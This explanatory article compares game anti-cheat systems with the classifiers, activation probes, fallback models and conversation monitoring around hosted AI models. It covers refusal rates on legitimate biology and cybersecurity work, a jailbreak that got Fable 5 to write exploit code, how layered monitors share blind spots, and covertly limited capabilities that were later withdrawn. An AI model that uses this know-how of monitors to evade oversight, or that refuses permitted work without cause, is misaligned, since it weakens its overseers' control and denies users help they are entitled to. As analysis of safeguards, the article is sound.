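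Juries convicted in 80% to 95% of the cases VACnet submitted. When Valve quietly extended VACnet to a two-against-two mode in March 2018, the conviction rate was 99% for a while, which McDonald attributed to cheaters not knowing about the change.

These are good figures for a system that selects cases, but they don't measure how many cheaters VACnet missed. Valve could raise the conviction rate by sending juries only the most extreme players, but it would then catch fewer cheaters. The model also learned from jurors' verdicts, so its agreement with juries partly measures how well it predicts jurors, including any mistakes they tend to share.

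McDonald left the verdict to people because a ban was permanent and shut the player out of 98% of CS:GO servers. If Valve had banned everyone VACnet selected, between 5% and 20% of those banned would have been players a jury declined to convict. Some of them may have been cheating without leaving enough evidence.

The checks put no load on players' computers, but they were expensive for Valve. CS:GO had about 600,000 five-against-five matches a day, and each took four minutes of processor time to analyse. That required about 1,700 processors running constantly, and Valve bought twice that number.

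### FairFight's averages

FairFight, which Battlefield V and Titanfall 2 used, relies on simpler statistics. *To ban or not to ban* (2024), an article from its vendor i3D.net, explains that the game studio first chooses what to measure, such as kills or deaths. FairFight collects enough data to establish the normal distribution of players' results, then raises an alert when someone does significantly better than the average player or their own past results. Comparing players with their own past is useful because a bad player who cheats may still only reach the average.

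The studio sets the thresholds and has to adjust them whenever the game changes, for instance when a new gun makes headshots easier. It also chooses the penalty. i3D.net recommends measures short of a ban, such as kicking a player out each time the aimbot acts or weakening the player's weapons. It complains that most publishers prefer to ban.

If results follow a normal distribution, about 1,350 of every million honest players score more than three standard deviations above the average, and about 32 score more than four above it. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 32, the best players in the game, will also miss any cheater who scores below them. Real results may not follow the distribution exactly, and if the best players are further above the average than it predicts, more of them will exceed a given threshold.

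The i3D.net article promises "little to no false positives" and later describes false positives as the biggest challenge for this kind of system. Outsiders cannot check the promise because FairFight's error rates are proprietary, as *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* notes.

### Why a 1% error rate is high

Suppose a game has a million players, of whom 1% cheat. A detector catches 95% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of the honest players. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 cheaters and 9,900 of the 990,000 honest players. More than half of the players it flags are innocent, even though it classifies about 99% of all players correctly.

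The company can require a second flag before it acts. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it again flags 9,025 of the 9,500 cheaters (95%) and 99 of the 9,900 honest players (1%). Almost 99% of the people flagged twice are cheaters, but 475 more cheaters escape than with one flag.

The calculation depends on that independence. An honest player with exceptionally fast reactions will have them in the next match too, so a second check of reaction times will probably flag that player again. This table keeps the correct flags at 9,025 and changes only how often the second check repeats the first check's false flags.

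| Wrong flags that the second check repeats | Cheaters flagged twice | Honest players flagged twice | Share of flagged players who cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 9,025 | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,025 | 990 | 90% |
| 50% | 9,025 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 100% | 9,025 | 9,900 | 48% |

The best second check therefore uses different evidence. Overwatch did this to some extent, because VACnet scored only a player's shots while jurors could also watch how the player moved. The jurors' votes were less independent of each other, but Valve combined them with a naive Bayes model, which treats each vote as independent evidence. A misleading recording may mislead most of the jurors who watch it, which would make a wrongful conviction more likely than the calculated 0.2% or less.

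A fault in the software can also affect many honest players at once. In January 2026, after an update to Counter-Strike 2, the successor to CS:GO, Valve banned a wave of players, most of whom said they had never cheated. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reports that one of them had helped design a map that Valve added in the same update. Valve had reversed some mistaken bans a month earlier.

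Detectors in live games also score the same players repeatedly. CS:GO had 600,000 matches a day with ten players each, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest players per match would have produced nearly 60,000 wrong flags a day. At that error rate, an honest player who plays 100 matches has a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag, if the errors are independent.

### Laboratory scores and real matches

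Published detectors often have much lower error rates than the one in this example. The systematic review reports a Minecraft detector with scores above 99%, based on 40 minutes of mouse data from 13 people. A CS:GO detector correctly classified 98.9% of aimbot samples and 99.2% of samples from triggerbots, which fire automatically when an opponent is in the player's sights. The detector reads the player's mouse and keyboard input because, as *Deep Learning and Multivariate Time Series for Cheat Detection in Video Games* explains, a detector based on the game's own data has to be rebuilt for every game.

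A larger study, by Weatherton, examined the racing game Mario Kart Wii and reported F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of cheating that the detector finds). An F1 score of 1 means both are perfect. Weatherton's models scored 0.77 when they classified single frames and 0.91 when they classified whole races. A race contains thousands of frames, so random errors in some of them matter less when classifying the whole race.

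Errors that persist throughout a race do not cancel out in this way. When Weatherton left out some anomalous recordings by the game's developers, the score for whole races rose to 0.96. There were no false positives among the other players, so the earlier ones must have come from the developers' recordings.

Zhang and colleagues tested HAWK under harder conditions, using ranked matches from a real CS:GO platform, with 56,041 players in total. They did not know which cheats people were using. They used the platform's bans as labels.

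| HAWK's test results | Aimbots | Wallhacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters in the test data | 884 | 1,025 |
| Cheaters flagged | 642 (73%) | 869 (85%) |
| Honest players in the test data | 8,163 | 9,249 |
| Honest players flagged | 2,326 (28%) | 2,347 (25%) |

Some of HAWK's apparent false positives were cheaters whom the platform had not caught yet. Many cheaters stay unbanned for weeks, so Zhang and colleagues checked the ban list again 65 days later and found that more of the flagged players had been banned. Even so, HAWK is unfit to ban anybody by itself, and its designers require a human reviewer to confirm every case. It gives reviewers a shorter list to check. About 22% of the players it flagged for aimbots were known cheaters, compared with 10% of everyone in the test.

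In most games the share of cheaters is well below 10%. If it were 1%, HAWK's error rates for aimbots would produce about 7,300 correct flags and 282,000 wrong ones per million players.

A perfect score on validation matches can be a poor guide to how a model will perform on other matches. In the same study, one of the simpler models, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), found all 967 wallhack users in the validation matches and flagged no honest players. On the separate test matches, it missed 274 of the 1,025 cheaters and flagged 1,166 players labelled honest. Its accuracy there was 86%, lower than the 90% it would have got by flagging nobody.

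Laboratory tests avoid most of these difficulties. The researchers know which cheat is running because they usually installed it themselves, and their volunteers have no account to lose, so they have no reason to cheat carefully. Thirteen people are also unlikely to include a world-class player whose aim resembles a bot's. Games also keep changing after the test. *Robust Vision-Based Cheat Detection in Competitive Gaming* (2021) describes a detector that examines the rendered picture. Its designers expected the appearance of games or cheats to drift eventually, so they added a check that shows when the detector's confidence no longer matches its training and the company needs to retrain it.

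### Cheats that look human

Cheat makers let customers choose how human an aimbot looks. It can snap instantly to a target or move the aim smoothly, and a cautious user can switch it on only for important fights. *GAN-Aimbots* (2022) went further and presented a proof-of-concept aimbot that used machine learning to imitate human mouse movements.

Zhang and colleagues argue that cheating will always leave traces, because cheaters have to outperform other players to gain anything from it. Their argument is convincing for a cheater who wins every fight, but much less so for a mediocre player who uses a cheat to become fairly good. Thousands of honest players are equally good, so only a sudden improvement or a mismatch between skills sets the cheater apart.

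McDonald was confident enough in VACnet to describe it in public. He reasoned that if cheat makers disguised their aim during the fraction of a second that the model examined, jurors would still recognise the cheating. Valve could then retrain the model on the new verdicts in about six hours. Cheat makers had far less data and would need months to build their own model to test against.

That argument works only for cheating that jurors can recognise. McDonald said that subtle cheats remained difficult. Harvard D3's *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*, a short paper about his talk, says VACnet is only good at catching blatant cheaters. If a jury acquits a careful cheater, the next version of the model learns from that verdict and becomes slightly more likely to treat such play as honest.

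Behavioural detection still limits what careful cheaters can do. An aimbot that has to stay within human limits spoils a match less than one that never misses.

Carmack's prediction that detectors would flag very good players as "subtle bots" has largely come true. i3D.net says the main difficulty with server-side detection is protecting skilled players from wrongful penalties. People also mistake skill for cheating, as EA found when Battlefield 6 players reported expert helicopter pilots. Schoen's claim that nobody could detect superhuman skill in general was too pessimistic about crude aimbots, but it looks about right for careful ones.

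### Automatic penalties in Counter-Strike 2

Counter-Strike 2 replaced CS:GO in September 2023, and its version of the system, VAC Live, can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheater. According to Steam Support, if the system disconnects a player for "irregular gameplay", that player and anyone who joined the match in the same party cannot play competitively for at least a day. Valve does not lift these suspensions, but they are easier to justify without a jury because they are much milder than a permanent ban.

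Valve has brought Overwatch back in a different role. In April 2024, it gave the system to a group of "trusted partners", according to Dot Esports, and in August 2026 it invited a limited number of players to try a new version. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* explains that reviewers now see short suspicious scenes instead of long stretches of a match, and answer four questions about aim assistance, wallhacks, automated jumping and bots. According to Понікарчик (2026), in *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*, their verdicts are used to train VACnet and have no direct effect on the suspect. Reviewers can therefore only help improve the next version of the model, and can no longer stop a wrong ban before it happens, as jurors could in 2018.

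The system's performance changed sharply during 2026. In the summer, Valve fixed an error that had let some offenders escape VACnet, according to PlayGround.ru's *VAC ожил*. Players were still unhappy in late September, when GamesRadar+'s *Counter-Strike 2 update adds new 3v3 mode, music, and chicken eggs* quoted the complaint that the game was "slowly dying without a working anti-cheat." From 9 October, players noticed VAC Live cancelling many more matches. Cheat sellers told their customers to avoid Premier, the main ranked mode, as Antipov reported in *Читеры в панике* (2026). By early December, GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that blatant cheaters, who had appeared in a third of matches, were almost gone.

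More frequent penalties also give cheaters a reason to try to get honest players penalised. Antipov (2026), in *Читеры нашли способ банить честных игроков в CS2. Античит попал в ловушку*, describes an alleged trap in which one team announces that it will lose on purpose and hides in smoke at its starting point. The opponents come and shoot them through the smoke for easy kills, and VAC Live supposedly penalises the opponents after several rounds. The story is plausible because HAWK counts kills through smoke as a sign of a wallhack. But nobody has independently reproduced the trap, and Valve keeps VACnet's criteria secret.

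In September, 3DM's *《CS2》曝严重漏洞 挂哥可伪造VAC封禁强行终止比赛* (2026) relayed similarly unconfirmed reports that some cheats let a losing player cancel the match by faking a ban.

### Delays, bans and new accounts

An immediate penalty protects the other players in the match, but it also lets the cheat maker learn what Valve can detect. According to i3D.net, cheat makers watch for reports of bans, withdraw the affected cheat and rewrite it within a day or two. Valve's older VAC scanner therefore waits between detecting a cheat and banning its user, as Counter-Strike Wiki's *VAC* explains. Cheaters can keep ruining matches during the delay, but many then lose their accounts in a single wave, and the maker cannot easily work out which version or feature led to the bans.

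Valve also will not tell banned players why it banned them, according to Steam Support's *CS2*. This keeps information from cheat makers, but it leaves an honest player with no specific accusation to answer. Steam Support will not remove a ban on request, although its *Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) System* says that Valve automatically removes any VAC ban it finds to be wrong.

A banned player can still open another account. Companies have several ways to make that harder:

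- **Linked accounts.** Steam lets people lend games to their families. If someone cheats in a borrowed game, the ban also applies to the owner, according to Steamworks, so a cheater cannot keep borrowing the same copy through new accounts.
- **Phone numbers.** A company can require a separate phone number for each account. The cheater then needs a new number as well as a new account, which is a nuisance but not much of an expense.
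- **Hardware bans.** Anti-cheat software can record the serial numbers of a computer's parts and refuse to let that computer play again. Cheaters can replace the parts or use a program that reports false numbers. The ban can also hit the wrong person, such as someone who buys the computer second-hand.

A hardware ban depends on a check on the player's own machine, because the server cannot read serial numbers itself. It therefore has the weakness Carmack described in 1999, unless a component such as the TPM confirms the computer's identity. AI companies also face misusers who can open new accounts after a ban, and they usually have no software on the customer's computer.

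Valve's Trust Score uses a player's behaviour in CS:GO and on Steam to predict how likely they are to be banned in the future, without deciding whether they have cheated. Players tend to be matched with others who have similar scores. This reduces the number of honest players who meet a cheater, though McDonald said it does not reduce cheating itself. A wrong prediction does less damage than a wrong ban, but an honest player with a low score gets worse matches and may never learn why.

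### Whether server-side detection lasts longer

Valve and i3D.net both present behavioural detection as harder to defeat than checks on the player's computer. In the announcement for his talk, McDonald (2018) called it robust because it works "without any client-side instrumentation." A cheat maker can reverse-engineer a client-side scanner on their own computer. VACnet's weights, thresholds and training data stay with Valve, so the cheat maker has to test cheats on real accounts and see which accounts Valve punishes.

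That is a real advantage, but cheat sellers do not have to run the experiments themselves, because every customer who plays with a particular setting provides another result. Delayed bans make the results slow and confusing, whereas VAC Live can reveal within a single match that a setting is too obvious. Valve has accepted that loss of secrecy to protect the people in the match.

Some cheating never gives a server enough evidence to detect it. VACnet, as McDonald described it, needed 140 shots, so it could not assess a player who had fired only a few. It also concentrated on aim, which a wallhack does not change. FairFight does not inspect the player's computer. The systematic review describes attack tests in which games relying on FairFight alone let many kernel-level attacks through.

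Few outsiders can check how well these systems work. McDonald said in his announcement that VACnet had reduced certain types of cheat by a factor of one hundred, but he did not name the types or explain how Valve counted them. His conviction rates date from 2018 and concern a game that Valve has since replaced. PC Gamer called the talk one of the only in-depth moments of transparency on the subject. HAWK's record looks poor beside these claims partly because its designers published its false positives.

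Valve has kept VACnet's basic method for more than eight years, a long time for an anti-cheat measure. Individual versions of the model stay effective for much less time. According to McDonald, a newly trained VACnet at first convicted almost everyone it selected, but cheaters soon adapted and Valve had to train it again.

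## Classifiers, probes and account checks around hosted models

A company that hosts an AI model can judge its users from what reaches its servers, as Valve judges players. It can also act earlier than Valve, because it can check the model's answer before sending it to the user. Valve's VACnet needed 140 shots to assess a player, and by then other players had already faced those shots.

Several developers strengthened these checks in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) states that companies released some new models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

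### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a hosted model how to grow a certain virus in the laboratory. A vaccine maker may need to know this, and so may someone planning an attack. Companies combine safeguards differently, but all of the following could apply to this request.

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model starts to answer. In Anthropic's designs, it is a small language model fine-tuned for the job. Blocking a request saves the computation needed to answer it, but the company has to run the classifier on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless. Because the classifier checks only the prompt, it may also pass a vague question that leads to a dangerous answer.

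The model then reads the request and may refuse it because of its training. While the model works, an activation probe reads its internal numerical states. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

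An output classifier reads the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, and a single flag stops the rest. Because it has to process everything the model writes, checking long answers takes a lot of compute. If it reads only the answer, it may miss instructions that make sense only alongside the question.

After a flag, the company can refuse the request or hand it to a weaker fallback model. With the fallback, a vaccine maker whose request was flagged gets a poorer answer instead of none. But the fallback model needs good safeguards too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

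Later, software or people can review the account's stored conversations. Only this review can connect requests made on different days or from different accounts, but it happens too late to withhold an answer, and it requires the company to keep its customers' conversations.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model generates examples of both kinds, and the classifiers learn from them. To change what the classifiers block, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the model they protect.

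The first version, which Sharma and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of requests in real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, write that the added cost and the refusals limited its usefulness. They developed a successor in three steps.

They first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This used 50% more compute than the old pair. They then put a second classifier, about a third of the size, in front of it. The smaller classifier screened all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one.

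In the final version, a probe does the first reading and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. For that traffic, the decision depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic tested each version by having people try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers, mainly by how many topics from a prepared list they covered. In this table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

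| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious attacks per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the best supported of these results. If the 2025 design still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the final design would add less than 1%.

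The improvement in refusals is smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. The researchers measured its rate in December 2025 by running it in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

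The attack rates depend on very few cases. Testers found 13 serious attacks in 695,000 attempts on the first system, and eight in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined (two, five and one). That is reasonable evidence that the newer systems are harder to defeat, but too little to rank them against each other.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage screens for sensitive topics. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology, for instance, and one that uses more compute examines those that are. Nearly all of the vaccine maker's questions would therefore go to the second stage, whereas Anthropic's first stage is meant to pass on only suspicious ones.

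### How a probe works

For every token, a linear probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

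Training a probe to score an answer while the model is still writing it is harder than it looks from the formula, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one may then turn to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared lesson, because one of the two conversations is labelled "harmful".

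Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This did not penalize the probe for scoring the lesson as harmless, but heavily penalized it for giving high scores in a harmless conversation. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not be enough to flag an answer. Their best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed collection of earlier jailbreak attempts, almost matching the Haiku-based classifier.

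While developing probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind found that existing designs that worked on short inputs did badly on long ones (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Pairing probes with language models prompted to act as classifiers gave the best accuracy while using little compute. Google now uses probes in the versions of Gemini it offers to the public.

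A probe works partly inside the model and partly outside it. It reads the model's internal states, which may reflect an understanding of the request that a small classifier would lack. But the probe's weights are separate from the model's, and software outside the model blocks the answer if the probe's score crosses a threshold. The company can therefore retrain the probe or move the threshold without altering the model.

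A probe is an external monitor, but it is tied to a particular model. Further training can change what the model's activations represent, so a probe may need retraining after a model update even if an ordinary text classifier could still work unchanged. BattlEye's memory scans also read a program's internal state, but they run on a computer the cheater controls. A hosted model's probe runs on the company's machines, and the user can influence what it reads only through the text of a request.

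### A hundred million conversations

Harmful requests are much rarer than cheating, which makes false positives a bigger problem. Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 950 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, and reviewing them all at two minutes each would take almost 3,400 hours.

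Suppose a second classifier with the same error rates checks everything the first one flagged, and the company acts only on conversations that both flag. If their errors are independent, about 900 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain. Nine in ten flags are now correct, and the reviewer needs about 33 hours to check them. However, the second classifier misses nearly 50 harmful conversations that the first one caught.

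As in cheat detection, the gain from adding a second check shrinks quickly if that check repeats the first one's mistakes. If the second check wrongly flags 10% of the harmless conversations it receives, 10,000 false flags remain and only about 8% of the remaining flags are correct.

Many more false positives are acceptable in a first stage that only selects conversations for closer examination than in one that blocks them. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, the probe would send 5.5 million of the 100 million conversations to the second stage, and the system would block about 50,000. Even if those 50,000 included all 1,000 harmful conversations, 98% of the blocked conversations would be harmless.

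Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Losing one answer, or getting it from a weaker model, is a nuisance. Losing an account over a single flag would be much worse, and at these rates almost everyone who lost one that way would be innocent.

### When two layers share a weakness

A company can also let either of two safeguards stop a request. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful requests. Out of 1,000, the first misses 100. If the second's errors have nothing to do with the first's, it catches 90 of those and only ten get through, or 1%. The general rule is:

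share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

The last number is 10% only if the two safeguards' errors are independent. If the second safeguard misses half of what the first one missed, 50 harmful requests get through. If it misses everything the first one missed, it adds no protection.

If either layer can block a conversation on its own, their false positives add up. Two independent classifiers that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless conversations would together flag about 200,000 in 100 million. Blocking only when both layers flag a conversation reduces false positives but lets through harmful conversations that either one misses. A combined score, such as the one in Anthropic's final system, is a compromise in which a strong signal from one part can outweigh a weak signal from the other.

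Layers from the same company can fail together for many reasons. Their designers may have trained them on the same examples from the same constitution, so all of them may miss a danger that nobody thought to write down. Attackers also look for requests that get past every layer, so failures coincide more often than in ordinary traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely their detectors agreed on a set of jailbreak attempts. The probe's scores were less similar to the Haiku-based classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were to each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers did together. Using different evidence evidently helped, even though all the detectors were trained on similar data. The probe's errors still weren't fully independent. It was trained on scores from a larger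 classifier, for example, and may have picked up some of that classifier's mistakes.

A review of the account's history uses evidence that none of these detectors has, so it is more likely to catch what they all miss.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest public example of safeguards outside the weights, because they are the same model. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, because it thought a general release needed stronger safeguards.

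On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with new classifiers. It gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. One set of weights could therefore serve three groups of customers. With refusal training alone, Anthropic would have had to train and test a different model for each group.

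Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When they flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic informed the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic expected the classifiers to flag some legitimate requests. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

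The average concealed large differences between users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, collected the experience of outside testers:

- Artificial Analysis, which runs a general index of AI ability, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks.
- Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%.
- Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

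Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused and once with those refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered almost 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which mostly tests other kinds of work, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

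The higher GPQA score measures what a customer with the fallback receives, and the lower one measures what Fable 5 is allowed to answer. Neither measures what the underlying model can do. Developers who used the API got a refusal unless they turned the fallback on, so the lower score was the relevant one for those who left it off.

Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and the secrecy caused trouble immediately. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company backed down on 10 June after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a revised description of these safeguards the next day. Users who don't know about a limit may trust a poor answer because they think it is the model's best, whereas a visible fallback lets them take their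 work elsewhere or complain about an error.

### The June shutdown

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

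Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also says it set its classifiers with a "safety margin", meaning it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only this margin, still some way from the dangerous material. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding within this margin.

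The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use. That fits Anthropic's account, since a block can fail without causing much harm. But an outsider who sees one failure cannot easily tell how wide the margin is, and Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to judge. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

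Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5's return to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

### Whether classifiers are quicker to repair

Supporters of external safeguards often argue that developers can repair them faster than they can retrain a model. The June repair supports this, as it took 18 days from the government's order to the end of the controls, including tests by a US government body. According to paddo, a benchmark company found within a day of Fable 5's return that its weights were unchanged, although users were complaining that it had become less intelligent. Those users were getting more of their answers from Opus 4.8.

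Those complaints resulted partly from the repair. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A company can quickly block a wider range of requests, but it needs longer to distinguish the dangerous ones accurately.

Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic preferred releasing it early with a crude filter to releasing it later with a better one. Improving the filter took almost two months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, consulting experts, preparing new training data and checking that the new version still caught dangerous requests. The update on 7 August reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

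Most of the gain went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

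There is reason to expect a classifier to be quicker to repair than a model, because a new classifier leaves the answers to unflagged requests unchanged. New refusal training might alter unrelated behaviour, so the developer would have to test the whole model again. The June dates are weaker evidence, since nobody has reported how long it would have taken to train the same changes into Fable 5. Hosted weights can also change quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had a good earlier version to go back to.

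Customers can still notice the effect. When Anthropic released version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos in September, Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. According to paddo, cybersecurity safeguards caused Fable to lose those points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Version 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, keeps this arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Mythos differs from Fable only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

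### What stored conversations reveal

An attacker can divide a project into harmless-looking questions and ask them over several weeks from different accounts. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time may find nothing to flag. For this reason, Anthropic began keeping all business customers' conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days when it launched Fable 5. It said it would use them to investigate new attacks and reduce false positives, and would not train models on them.

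The rule affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. It changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations the company already kept. Anthropic deletes data kept under the rule after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

A longer record can also protect innocent users from a hasty ban. If each harmless conversation has a 0.1% chance of a wrong flag and the errors are independent, a user who has 300 such conversations in a month has a 26% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.4% chance of three or more. A company that waited for a third flag before banning would spare nearly all such users. Waiting would help a virologist less, because their daily work keeps resembling what the classifier is built to detect.

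Anthropic reports that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, so banning the account could also punish the victim of the theft.

Many customers objected to the new storage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known abstract reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored its secret questions. Banks, law firms and drug companies work under rules about who may read certain documents, and some would also have had to notify all their clients and amend contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that safety monitoring now came alongside "potential government visibility". The terms for Fable 5's return gave that warning more weight. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from the US commerce secretary reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to notify the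 government of malicious activity.

In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning, without the prompts or answers (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The customer can keep the data on its own infrastructure or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

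Anthropic responded to its customers' objections on 1 September with a similar system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), businesses can keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by 23 November business customers could keep their prompts and responses on their own servers.

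This moves part of the check back to the customer's side of the trust boundary. Anthropic still runs the detection, but the customer holds the evidence and decides how to respond. This should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them, much as a computer's owner wants antivirus software to succeed. It is weaker if the organisation itself is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, so the system's safety depends partly on how carefully Anthropic chooses them.

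### Copying a model through its answers

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at many exchanges together. A competitor can send a hosted model millions of questions, each of which may be ordinary, and train its own model on the answers, a form of distillation. According to the Center for AI Safety, in June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

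Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, but it also gives a safety reason. A copy could have nearly the same abilities without any of the classifiers, and its owner could release it to anyone. Hosting prevents customers from downloading the original weights, but it cannot stop them from training a copy on the model's answers.

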